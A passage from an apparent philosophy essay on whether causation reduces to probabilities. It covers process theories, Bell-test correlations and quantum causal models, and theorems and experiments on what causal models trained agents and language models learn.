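In other cases no suitable process exists. One is the earlier example of the gardener whose plant died for lack of water. Biology has more important examples, such as the control of genes in bacteria. A repressor molecule normally stops a gene from being expressed. An inducer molecule disables the repressor, and the gene becomes active. Biologists say that the inducer causes gene expression, although it passes nothing relevant to the gene. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that in many ordinary causal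 claims, too, the cause only disables something that was preventing the effect.

Dowe treats omissions and preventions as cases of a separate relation that resembles causation. He explains this relation partly by counterfactuals about genuine causation. This keeps the theory consistent, but it means that much of what biologists call causation is only this similar relation, and it brings back the counterfactuals that Salmon hoped to avoid.

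The social sciences raise another difficulty for process theories. If Mary asks Peter to stand up and he does, some energy passes from her mouth to his ear. The energy hardly explains his response, since the same words in a letter might have had the same effect, and an equally loud sentence in a language he didn't know would not. Kistler mentions a similar objection about news that spreads through a chain of telephone calls. All parties agree that physical interactions underlie the calls, but describing the exchange of energy would tell us almost nothing about who learned what. The question of whether interest rates affect inflation is even further removed from any particular exchange of momentum.

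General relativity has no energy conservation law that holds in every region of space-time, so Kistler restricts the theory to regions where space-time is nearly flat. He also notes that it describes causation in the actual world and may not apply to a fairy tale in which a spell works at a distance. Defenders can compare their claim to the claim that water is H₂O. People learned what water is by discovering this, though they had understood the word "water" long before. But philosophers dispute whether "cause" names a single natural kind in the way "water" does.

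### Production and dependence

Perhaps process and probabilistic theories describe different relations. The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that we use "cause" for both production and dependence. One event produces another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second. Production is local, intrinsic (it depends only on what happens along the chain) and transitive (if A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C). An effect depends on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause, and dependence need not have any of these properties.

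Dependence and production can each occur without the other. Gene expression depends on the inducer, although the inducer doesn't produce it. In an example from Kistler, cells called microglia clear debris from the brain, but other cells called astrocytes would have cleared it if the microglia hadn't, so the result didn't depend on the microglia that produced it. Even here, a process theorist has to explain why the astrocytes' own minor physical exchanges with the debris don't count as producing the result.

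Kistler sees the two kinds of theory as complementary. On his view, causal models describe how one type of thing depends on another, while processes connect particular events and underlie the models' arrows. This fits the smoking example, where smoking raises the rate of cancer in general and a process in Jane Doe's lungs connects her smoking with her tumour. But dependence can also hold in a single case, so the distinction between dependence and production doesn't match the one between general and single cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives the example that how much Obama exercises affects how much Obama weighs, which is a claim about one person. The death of one plant can likewise depend on one gardener's failure to water it.

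If Hall is right, a reductionist can limit the thesis to dependence and leave production to physics. That would remove the objection that probabilities don't determine what happened in Jane Doe's lungs, but not the problem raised by the factory example, which concerns dependence.

Process theories don't make probabilities unnecessary either. The laws that govern collisions work equally well in reverse, so when two balls exchange momentum, the exchange itself doesn't show which event was the cause and which the effect. Dowe, whose process theory is the leading one, therefore needed a separate account of causal direction. He based it on one-sided forks, the patterns of conditional independence that Reichenbach had used to give time a direction. In Dowe's account, a process that belongs to no such fork takes the direction of most forks in the surrounding network.

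## Entangled particles: correlations that no common cause screens off

Cartwright's factory violates the Markov condition only if nothing hidden determines whether a run succeeds, and a sceptic can always reply that something does. Some correlations in quantum physics rule out that reply.

Two particles are entangled if quantum theory describes them by a joint state that doesn't divide into a separate state for each. Imagine a source that sends such particles in opposite directions, one to a detector on the left and one to a detector on the right. Each detector has a switch with positions 0 and 1, which sets the direction along which it measures the particle, and a lamp that shows + or −. For every pair, someone at each detector picks a switch position at random. In the version that Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, describe,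 the lamps agree this often:

| Left switch | Right switch | Lamps agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 0 | 1 | 85% |
| 1 | 0 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 15% |

Each lamp by itself shows + half the time, whatever the positions of the switches.

### Bell's bound

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no common cause can screen off the lamps from each other in experiments like this. John Clauser and three colleagues published the usual version of the argument in 1969.

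Let X and Y be the left and right switches, and let A and B be the left and right lamps, with + counted as 1 and − as −1. E(x, y) is the average of A × B when the switches are at x and y, which equals the chance that the lamps agree minus the chance that they differ. Now define

S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1)

Suppose that a common cause L, as complicated as we like, screens off the lamps from each other, so that given L each lamp depends only on its own switch. For a fixed L, let a₀ and a₁ be the average values of A at the two positions of the left switch, and b₀ and b₁ those of B on the right. Then the averages of the products are products of the averages, and S for that L is

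a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Since a₀ and a₁ lie between −1 and 1, this is at most |b₀ + b₁| + |b₀ − b₁|, which is twice the larger of |b₀| and |b₁|, and so at most 2. If people choose the switch positions independently of L, then L has the same distribution in all four rows of the table, so the overall S is an average of numbers no greater than 2.

The exact chance of agreement in the first three rows of the table is 1/2 + 1/(2√2). Each of the four terms therefore adds 1/√2 to S, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83, which is the largest value quantum theory allows.

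Adding chance at the detectors doesn't help a common cause explain the correlations. *Bell's go theorem* (2026) restates Arthur Fine's result that whenever a common cause of this kind can explain them, so can one that fixes in advance what each lamp will show at each switch position. So, unlike in the factory, no hidden variable can restore screening off if it is independent of the switches and each lamp depends only on it and the lamp's own switch.

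### The tests

Alain Aspect's group measured violations of Bell's bound in the early 1980s, using photons from calcium atoms. *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) explains that early tests were not conclusive because the detectors missed many photons. A common cause could have produced the violation by making the detectors miss the pairs that would have kept the correlations within the bound. Aspect's group also tried to rule out signals between the detectors, but a predetermined signal controlled the detector settings, so the choices were not truly independent.

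According to *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026), experiments with ions solved the detection problem in 2001 and 2008. In 2015 several experiments solved it while also ruling out any signal between the detectors at or below the speed of light. One of them used electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart. In the Big Bell Test of 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the settings for 13 experiments.

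Physicists are still closing narrower loopholes in Bell tests. *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) covers tests that encode entanglement in photons' arrival times. Such tests usually discard some events, and this selection could create a correlation, as in the hospital example. In *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole*, Agüero, Bourdieu and colleagues (2026) address the possibility that measurements finish later than physicists assume, which would leave time for a signal to pass between them.

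### The dilemma

The lamps are correlated, so by Reichenbach's principle either one affects the other or they have a common cause. If one affects the other, the influence travels faster than light, which relativity seems to forbid. If they have only a common cause, that cause should screen them off from each other, but Bell's argument shows that it can't.

The quantum state of the pair can't be the common cause in a classical causal model. Wood and Spekkens point out that the source prepares the same state every time, and something that never varies can't explain a correlation in such a model. The lamps remain correlated given that state.

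*Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario* (2026) lists four assumptions that conflict with the quantum predictions when taken together:

- Each measurement has a single result, which is the same for everyone.
- Causes influence only what a signal no faster than light could reach later.
- The experimenters' choices are free.
- Classical causal models explain the correlations.

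Everett's interpretation, which Papineau favours, rejects the assumption of single results. Most of the other responses reject one of the remaining three.

### What the independencies leave out

Wood and Spekkens compare this experiment with one in which both detectors use the same two directions. In the second case, the lamps always agree when the switches match and agree half the time when they don't. A common cause easily explains this. Each pair of particles could carry the results of two coin tosses, one for each switch position, and each lamp could show the result for its switch's position.

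Both experiments have the same independencies. The switches are independent of each other, and each lamp is independent of the distant switch given its own. (With perfectly entangled pairs, each lamp is also independent of its own switch. Wood and Spekkens treat this as a coincidence and remove it by using slightly less entangled pairs.) An algorithm that looks only at independencies and allows for hidden common causes therefore draws the same conclusion about both:

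X → A ← L → B ← Y

This graph can be correct for the experiment with matching directions, but no classical variable L can produce the 85% observed in the other experiment. The difference lies in the strength of the correlations, which a reduction based only on the pattern of conditional independence leaves out.

### A hidden influence

A classical graph can reproduce the table if one side influences the other. Suppose that the left lamp lights first and shows + or − like a fair coin. The right lamp then agrees with it 85% of the time, or 15% of the time if both switches are at 1. The right lamp has three direct causes:

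A → B, X → B, Y → B

Although the left switch affects the right lamp, nobody can use it to send a message. With the right switch at 1, the chance that the right lamp shows + is

- 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5 if the left switch is at 0
- 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.5 if the left switch is at 1

Now suppose the left lamp shows + 60% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.57 and 0.43, so people on the left could send messages faster than light by moving their switch. Such messages are impossible in quantum theory. The model rules them out only if the left lamp is exactly fair, just as a one-time pad fully hides its message only if its random bits are exactly fair. X and B are then independent even though the graph has an arrow from X to B, so faithfulness fails.

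Wood and Spekkens prove that every classical causal graph for these correlations needs fine-tuning of this kind. The independencies listed earlier imply that X is independent of B, and Y of A. So without fine-tuning, there can be no arrow or hidden common cause between X and Y, X and B, or Y and A. Each lamp depends on its own switch, so the two must have some causal link. An arrow from A to B would then make X correlate with B through A, and an arrow from B to A would make Y correlate with A through B. The lamps can therefore be linked only by a hidden common cause. In that case Bell's bound applies, but the experiments violate it.

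The theorem also covers two more exotic proposals. On one, called superdeterminism, something in the past influences both the lamps and the experimenters' choices. On the other, influences travel backward in time. Each can reproduce the correlations without anything moving faster than light, but each needs fine-tuning to hide its extra causal links. Cavalcanti (2017), in *Classical causal models for Bell and Kochen-Specker inequality violations require fine-tuning*, proved a stronger version, which doesn't assume that the switches are independent of each other. Pearl and Cavalcanti (2019), in *Classical causal models cannot faithfully explain Bell nonlocality or Kochen-Specker contextuality*, extended it to any number of detectors. (This Pearl is J. C. Pearl, not Judea Pearl.)

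### Accepting the fine-tuning

Some physicists accept a hidden influence. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them, so the setting on one side can affect the outcome on the other faster than light. The influence stays hidden as long as the positions follow a particular distribution, called quantum equilibrium. Wood and Spekkens report Antony Valentini's argument that systems evolve towards this distribution. That would explain the fine-tuning, as a thermostat does in the case of a room. But since no system reaches equilibrium perfectly, faster-than-light signals should be possible in principle, and Valentini accepts this consequence.

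A reductionist who accepts a hidden influence has to say which way it runs. The model above would produce exactly the same table if the right lamp behaved like a fair coin and the left lamp depended on it and on both switches. Spohn's definition would use the time order to decide, but in relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which lamp lit first. The definition would then make the left lamp a cause of the right one for some observers, and the reverse for others. The de Broglie–Bohm theory settles the order by assuming a preferred frame of reference, which ordinary experiments cannot detect. If the theory is correct, the direction of the influence is a causal fact that the probabilities of switches and lamps don't determine.

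### Limiting the Markov condition

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines don't think the apparent failure of the Markov condition in quantum experiments is a reason to give it up elsewhere. This is a sensible policy for researchers such as epidemiologists, who don't study entangled particles.

Papineau explains why causal inference still works outside such experiments. He derives the Markov condition from deterministic laws and independent noise terms. If outcomes are not determined, they can be coordinated even when everything that influences them is independent. He thinks entangled particles show such coordination only under carefully controlled conditions. Normally the particles first interact with many other things, and the results are independent. Most systems therefore behave as if they were deterministic, and he calls them "pseudo-deterministic".

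This explains well why causal inference works, but it is harder to turn into an account of what causation is. Papineau's thesis requires deterministic laws, so in an indeterministic world he has to count pseudo-deterministic systems as causal too. The Markov condition then holds for causal systems partly because the theory leaves out systems that violate it. The theory also can't exclude the Bell experiment just because particles are small, since the lamps are ordinary visible objects.

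A reductionist who dismissed the correlations as selection effects would still have other correlations to account for. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) proposes that the correlation between the two outcomes arises from selecting part of a larger collection of cases, but it assumes the wider correlations in that collection without explaining them.

### Quantum common causes

Another response is to change what a common cause has to do. Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, keep the part of Reichenbach's principle that says correlated things must have a causal link. They replace the part that says a complete common cause L of A and B screens them off:

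P(A, B | L) = P(A | L) × P(B | L)

Judea Pearl's theorem derives this from functions and independent noise terms. Allen and colleagues replace the functions with unitary evolution, the reversible change that an isolated quantum system undergoes, and the noise terms with independent quantum systems that each influence only one of the effects. For a quantum system Q that is the complete common cause of systems Q₁ and Q₂, they then prove that

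ρ(Q₁Q₂ | Q) = ρ(Q₁ | Q) ρ(Q₂ | Q)

Here ρ(Q₁ | Q) is a matrix that describes how the state of Q₁ depends on the state of Q, much as P(A | L) describes how A depends on L. If the matrices have nonzero entries only on their diagonals, those entries are ordinary probabilities and the quantum rule reduces to the classical one. In general the matrices have other nonzero entries too, and the particles can satisfy the quantum rule even though the lamps violate Bell's bound. The quantum rule changes the idea of fixing the common cause at a known value. Textbook quantum theory provides no joint probability distribution for a system and its later effects, so we can't condition on the system as we would on parental income.

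Barrett, Lorenz and Oreshkov (2019), in *Quantum Causal Models*, extend the rule to any graph without cycles, and prove that d-separation matches a quantum form of conditional independence. For recorded variables such as switches and lamps, *Emergent causal order and time direction* (2026) notes that d-separation still implies ordinary conditional independence. The graph

X → A ← Q → B ← Y

therefore entails, without any fine-tuning, that moving one switch makes no difference to the distant lamp. It is the graph that the algorithm drew, but with a quantum common cause.

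The conditional independencies did identify the right arrows, which a reductionist might welcome, but they don't define the arrows in these models. Barrett and colleagues define causal influence by unitary evolution. Roughly, one system influences another if an operation on the first can change the state of the second. The independencies follow from that, just as they follow from laws and noise terms in Papineau's theory. Even the quantum form of independence concerns the results of possible interventions, so an account based on it would resemble Woodward's more than a reduction to observed probabilities.

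Physicists also disagree about which quantum rule is right. Pienaar and Brukner (2014), in *A graph-separation theorem for quantum causal models*, replace d-separation with a rule that doesn't assume the common cause principle. In *Quantum causal models via QBism* (2018), a common cause and a common effect place the same constraints on correlations. On that rule, independencies could not distinguish a fork from a collider, so reductionists could not use that difference to find the direction of causation, as they had hoped. *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026) reviews models that allow cycles, for processes in which the causal order is indefinite. According to *Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario*, even generalised causal explanations conflict with quantum theory when one observer treats another as a quantum system, if results are absolute and choices are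 free.

### How much the exception matters

If screening off by common causes were part of what causation is, there could be no exceptions to it. The principle might hold in the actual world if the de Broglie–Bohm theory is true. But a world with the same correlations and no hidden influence also seems possible, so the principle isn't a necessary truth. Entangled particles are stronger evidence than the factory example, because experiments have established their correlations, whereas the factory's are stipulated.

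Entanglement doesn't refute every reduction, however. On the definition that Papineau adapted from Hausman, everything correlated with a cause must also be correlated with its effect. With slightly less than perfect entanglement, each switch correlates with its own lamp but not with the other lamp, so by this definition neither lamp causes the other. The definition also makes each switch a cause of its own lamp. These answers are right if the pair is a quantum common cause but wrong if there is a hidden influence between the two sides, and we can't determine which is the case from the probabilities of the switches and lamps.

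## Trained agents: what causal models they must learn, and from what data

If the reductive thesis is true, a learning system could in principle get all its causal knowledge from records of what happens when nobody interferes, provided the records cover enough variables. Engineers can investigate this question with AI systems, because they can choose what a system learns from and then test how it performs in new situations.

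Suppose a ferry company trains a system to decide each morning whether to sail. The system receives the barometer reading from the earlier example, but not the atmospheric pressure. It scores 1 for sailing in calm weather, −1 for sailing in a storm and 0 for staying in port, so it should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below one half. That chance is 0.66 when the needle has fallen and 0.13 when it has not. The best policy is therefore to stay in port when the needle has fallen and to sail otherwise.

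The system can learn this policy from past records without learning why needle readings and storms are correlated. The policy would still be best if the barometer made the pressure drop, or if the storm did, because all three causal graphs can generate the same probabilities. As long as those probabilities stay the same, a wrong causal belief does not make the system's decisions worse.

Now someone jams the needle in the fallen position. The chance of a storm is 0.31, as on an average day, so the ferry should sail. A system that keeps to its old policy stays in port and gives up an expected 0.38 points a day. If barometers caused storms, staying in port would be right. The best decision after the probabilities change, which machine-learning researchers call a distributional shift, therefore depends on the causal graph.

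### Finding where the choice flips

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that copes well with enough shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples are jamming the needle and reversing its reading. A shift can also be a mixture of two interventions, one happening with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is how far its policy's expected score falls below that of the best policy.

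The proof uses mixtures to turn the agent's decisions into measurements. Suppose the ferry system always makes the best decision, and we want to recover the chance of a storm at low pressure, p, from its behaviour alone. We hide the barometer and tell the system that with probability q someone has lowered the pressure, and that otherwise someone has made the weather calm. The expected score for sailing is

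q(1 − 2p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 2pq

Staying in port scores 0. The system therefore sails when q is small, stays when q is large, and switches where 2pq = 1. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

For normal pressure, we mix in a forced storm, because with forced calm the system would always sail. The system switches at q = 0.556, which gives a storm chance of 0.1. Since setting the pressure changes the chance of a storm from 0.1 to 0.8, pressure causes storms.

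We can even find out how reliably low pressure moves the needle. This time the system sees the barometer. With probability q someone has lowered the pressure, and otherwise someone has both made the weather calm and pushed the needle down. If low pressure moves the needle with probability r, a system that sees a fallen needle should switch where

0.6qr = 1 − q

A switch at q = 0.649 gives r = 0.9, without our having to look at the weather. In the general proof, we work out how each variable behaves when interventions fix all the others, and draw an arrow to it from each one that affects it. This recovers the graph and its probabilities for all variables that affect the score, including those that affect it only through what the agent sees.

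Real agents make mistakes, but if an agent's regret stays below some small bound under every shift, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to that bound. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected score between the two choices, they recovered the right graph about 90% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed half the time.

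They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret. So a list of the agent's decisions under every shift carries the same information as a causal model. But the agent need not contain anything resembling a graph, since a table of the best decision for each shift would also satisfy the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

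- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. Sailing doesn't change the weather, but a robot that moves objects around would break this condition. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- No single decision is best in every state of the environment.
- Whoever recovers the model knows the scoring rule and has a causally sufficient list of variables. The agent need not observe all of them.
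- The environment is not one of a set of finely balanced exceptions with measure zero. For example, a variable might change only how widely another one varies and not its average, and then it may never affect the best decision.

The agent must also cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including interventions that create storms. No ferry company would train its system that thoroughly, but we may still be able to recover part of the graph from an agent that copes with fewer shifts.

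The theorem doesn't cover how an agent could acquire this ability. Richens and Everitt don't restrict the agent to observational data, and they expect most agents to learn partly by acting. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that independencies are enough. If the ferry system's records came only from undisturbed days, they would fit all three graphs equally well, and no training method could produce the right decision about a jammed needle in all three cases.

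Richens and Everitt draw the same conclusion for systems that predict one variable from another. For example, a program that diagnoses a disease from a symptom must learn whether the disease causes the symptom if it is to keep working after a vaccine makes the disease rarer. It can't learn this from its training data without extra assumptions, such as the additive noise in Hoyer's method. But it might learn it from unlabelled data collected after the vaccination, because the symptom will also become rarer if the disease causes it, and will stay as common if the symptom causes the disease.

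The theorem also assumes that a causal graph describes the environment, so an interventionist can't use it to prove that causal structure is something beyond probabilities. Richens and Everitt justify the assumption by Reichenbach's principle that every correlation has a causal explanation, but entangled particles have made the classical form of that principle doubtful. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the probabilities of an undisturbed system almost never determine all the effects of interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem adds that the way a single decision responds to interventions is almost always enough to determine them.

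### Bets on long tasks

An agent may face new goals rather than a changed environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied environments with finitely many states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals.

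We can recover a transition probability by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes such a bet. Suppose that a robot's attempts to grip a cup succeed 70% of the time. Its goal is to make 100 attempts, but its first action must commit it to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". The best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 upwards. The value of k at which the robot switches therefore reveals the probability of 0.7, even if nobody observes its attempts.

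An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. Let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of reaching any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the robot's grip, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Agent's chance of success, as a share of the best possible | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
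|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Even a poor agent must have learned accurate transition probabilities if it retains some minimum competence on very long tasks. It may still know little about rare transitions, because an error of 0.02 is small for a probability of 0.7 but is 20 times a probability of 0.001. An agent that pursues only goals it must reach immediately after its first action need not have learned any transition probabilities.

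Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent still did well on average. These results are encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

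In March 2026 Nayebi extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. The argument starts from how much an agent loses by betting badly. If one option would succeed 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse one a fraction w of the time loses a fraction 0.75w of its best possible success rate. So an average loss of 3% on such bets means it picks the worse option only 4% of the time. An agent that rarely chooses wrongly must be sensitive to the probabilities that separate good bets from bad ones.

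Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. If two histories look the same at present but lead to different futures, an agent that bets well on those futures must remember what distinguishes the histories. It doesn't need to represent differences that have no effect on its bets under any goal.

### Is the recovered model causal?

A transition probability is the probability of the next state given an action, and it may reflect only a correlation between the two. Kori and Russo (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that it gives the effect of the action if someone randomises the actions, or if nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the outcome once the current state is known. Otherwise it is only a prediction. Nayebi states a similar assumption explicitly and concludes that, under it, the agent's policy reveals the effects of its actions,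 at least approximately.

These effects are only part of a causal model. Suppose the state includes both the pressure and the barometer reading, and one affects the other within a single time step. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities will almost always fit an arrow in either direction. An agent can plan perfectly with these probabilities, since they give the results of everything it can do, but it may not know what would happen if someone else jammed the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

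Nayebi shows that an agent's choices also leave counterfactuals undetermined. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same half, or each might cure exactly the patients the other would not. An agent can make the best possible choice for every new patient without knowing which is true, so we can't tell from its choices whether a patient who died after taking one medicine would have survived with the other. The exception is a deterministic environment, where knowing the result of each action leaves nothing else to learn.

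### Reading about experiments

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model can't intervene on anything during this stage, and some critics have inferred from this that it can learn only correlations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that this conclusion is too strong.

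A system might learn about the weather from a table of pressure, barometer needle position and storms for every day of the past century. It might instead read the notebook of an experimenter who tossed a coin each morning, pushed the needle down whenever the coin landed heads, and recorded a storm on 31 of the next 100 such days. The system is equally passive in both cases, but the notebook contains the results of interventions, labeled as interventions. In Dawid's terms, it includes the variable that records whether someone observed the needle's position or set it. A passive learner can therefore have interventional data, so the limits on causal discovery from observational data don't automatically apply to a system that reads text.

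Text can also state causes outright. In some experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the training data were too confounded to show which feature mattered, but natural-language explanations still let the agents learn what to do in new cases. However, text covers only the experiments people have run and chosen to report, and some reported "experiments" are not interventions in Woodward's sense. For example, a report would mislead the reader if the experimenter had watched the pressure before pushing the needle.

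A passive learner may learn how to experiment, which is more general than learning the results of particular experiments. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with agents that learned only to predict an expert program's actions. Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new causal graph. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make one particular variable as large as possible. In all the training data, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly.

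In the test, D did affect E, and sometimes it was the best variable to change. The agent found the link by experimenting during the test, since observation alone was not enough, and it scored close to the maximum. Its choices were much closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or following the correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five relevant ones, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those, even in combinations it had never encountered.

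Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. When its prompt included a few examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the strategy to new cases. Chinchilla is now very old, and developers also train current language models by letting them act and rewarding success, so these models are no longer purely passive learners.

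An agent that can act still has to choose its experiments. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, 2025) built agents that seek out situations in which they are unsure of the causal graph. This helps when a causal link depends on circumstances, as when pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. Zhao and colleagues point out that a set of interventions can determine a whole graph if, for every arrow, at least one intervention targets exactly one of the two variables it joins. Their agents check links by intervening. In a simulated chemistry task, removing this check reduced accuracy on unfamiliar states from 63% to 48% when the graph was a fork, but made little difference when it was a chain. The margins of error for the fork result were wide, and the reduction was smaller when the task contained more noise.

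### From stated correlations to causes

Other researchers have tested whether language models can infer causes from correlations stated in the question. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test with more than 200,000 questions. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. The variables are letters, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training about smoking or the weather.

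The anxiety example would take roughly this form. In a closed system of three variables, A and H are correlated, W and H are correlated, and A and W are independent. Does A directly cause H? The answer is yes, because the collider A → H ← W is the only graph that fits. In the season, rain and sprinkler example, the answer to whether the season causes rain is "no", meaning that the claim doesn't follow, because a claim counts as valid only if it holds in every Markov equivalent graph. Jin and colleagues generated all graphs with two to six variables, treating graphs that differ only in their labels as the same, and used d-separation to work out the answers.

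All 17 models tested, including early versions of GPT-3, performed close to chance. Further training on the questions helped, but performance dropped again on questions with renamed variables or different wording. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure here because fewer than 19% of the claims are valid, so a model could be right 81% of the time by always answering no.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved the results of five language models by changing only the instructions. They broke each problem into the steps of the PC algorithm and asked about one step at a time, including the earlier answers in each new question. The improvement remained after renaming and rewording. This suggests that part of the earlier difficulty was organising a long deduction.

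Much stronger models have since replaced the ones both teams tested, so these results don't indicate what language models can do now.

The design of Corr2Cause is still instructive because it tests the inference claim on its own. The answer key assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and under those assumptions an ordinary computer program can answer every question. A perfect score would show that a model can carry out the logic of the PC algorithm, but not that it could predict the result of an intervention when those assumptions fail, as they do with Hesslow's contraceptive pills.

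### Causal models for language-model agents

Many language models now work as agents that use software tools. They must predict the effects of their own actions, and records of other people's actions can mislead them. Suppose that half of a shop's orders are for items in stock, and that only those orders ship. Staff usually check the stock before they update a payment, so they update 90% of the payments for items in stock and 10% of the rest. In the records, 90% of payment updates lead to a shipment. But if an agent updates payments without checking the stock, only half of those orders will ship.

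Song and Cai's conference paper *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2027, released in October 2026) proves that a hidden common cause of actions and outcomes leaves an error in predictions about interventions that no amount of observational data can remove. Their system, Causal Compose, divides the environment into parts, such as payments and shipping, and builds a causal graph from repeated cases in which an action in one part precedes a change in another. When the language model proposes an action, the system can check whether the prerequisites are in place, predict the effects and send the proposal back for revision.

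In a simulation, Song and Cai increased the influence of a hidden common cause from zero to its maximum. The mean squared error rose from 0.04 to 16.3 for a model trained on observed sequences but stayed at 0.04 for a model with the true causal graph. In another simulation, the causal model's advantage fell by almost half as an observed variable became a better indicator of the hidden cause. A reductionist would expect this, since adding the right variables should make observational predictions more accurate.

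Song and Cai then compared several kinds of world model on household tasks described in text (the ALFWorld benchmark) and customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline (τ-bench). The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed:

| World model | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Observed sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Correlations | 35.1 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
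| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Causal Compose did best in all three settings. On the household test, which had 134 tasks, its lead over the sequence model is about two standard errors if we treat each score as a single independent run, and its lead over having no world model is about 1.3. Many of the customer-service scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests only about 21 tasks in each domain, so a five-point difference could be a single task. Song and Cai give no confidence intervals for these scores and describe such results as diagnostic comparisons. They don't name the language model they used.

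Surprisingly, agents with the true causal graph did worse than agents with Causal Compose, which has to discover its graph. Song and Cai conclude that an agent also needs help in using causal information. In one test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75%, although the causal graph stayed the same. Task scores therefore depend both on whether an agent has the right causal information and on whether it acts on it, so they are weak evidence about which kind of information the agent has learned.

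Their guarantee for the discovered graph is also one-sided. With enough evidence, the system will probably find every true link, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many false links it adds. Under the rule they analyse, one successful check is enough to keep a link, so a coincidence could add a false one.

### Telling the two kinds of model apart

The rival accounts suggest different things that a trained system could be missing, but none of them directly predicts how well it will perform, because they are about what causation is.

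A reductionist would say that a ferry system that fails when the needle jams has too few variables. Suppose the barometer has a spring that sometimes sticks, independently of the weather, and lowers the needle, and suppose the records include the state of the spring. Storms follow on 31% of the days when it sticks. A system could learn from these records, without an experiment, that lowering the needle doesn't cause storms. Papineau's current theory suggests much the same, since the spring is an independent source of variation. But the system still has to treat a hand moving the needle like a stuck spring, which means assuming that the hand has no connection with the pressure.

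An interventionist would say that the system lacks knowledge of what happens when someone sets the needle. That knowledge can come from experiments, reports of experiments, or, if the spring acts as an intervention, records of the spring. On a process account, a system might make perfect decisions and still not know what caused a particular storm, because it can decide well without tracing how the air moved. The theorems about agents are consistent with this, since they recover the effects of actions but not the processes behind them.

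An experiment could at least show whether a system has learned more than a pattern of independencies. Researchers would simulate two worlds and give the variables meaningless names, so that a language model couldn't recall facts about barometers. In one world, pressure moves the needle and causes storms. In the other, the needle changes the pressure, which causes storms. If no one interfered, the two worlds would produce identical records. The researchers would then ask the system for the chance of a storm if someone pushes the needle down, which is 0.31 in the first world and 0.66 in the second.

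A system trained only on these records has no basis for giving different answers in the two worlds, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Researchers need to test both worlds, because a language model that has only learned the slogan "correlation is not causation" might always answer 0.31 for the pushed needle, and would look competent if they tested only the first world.

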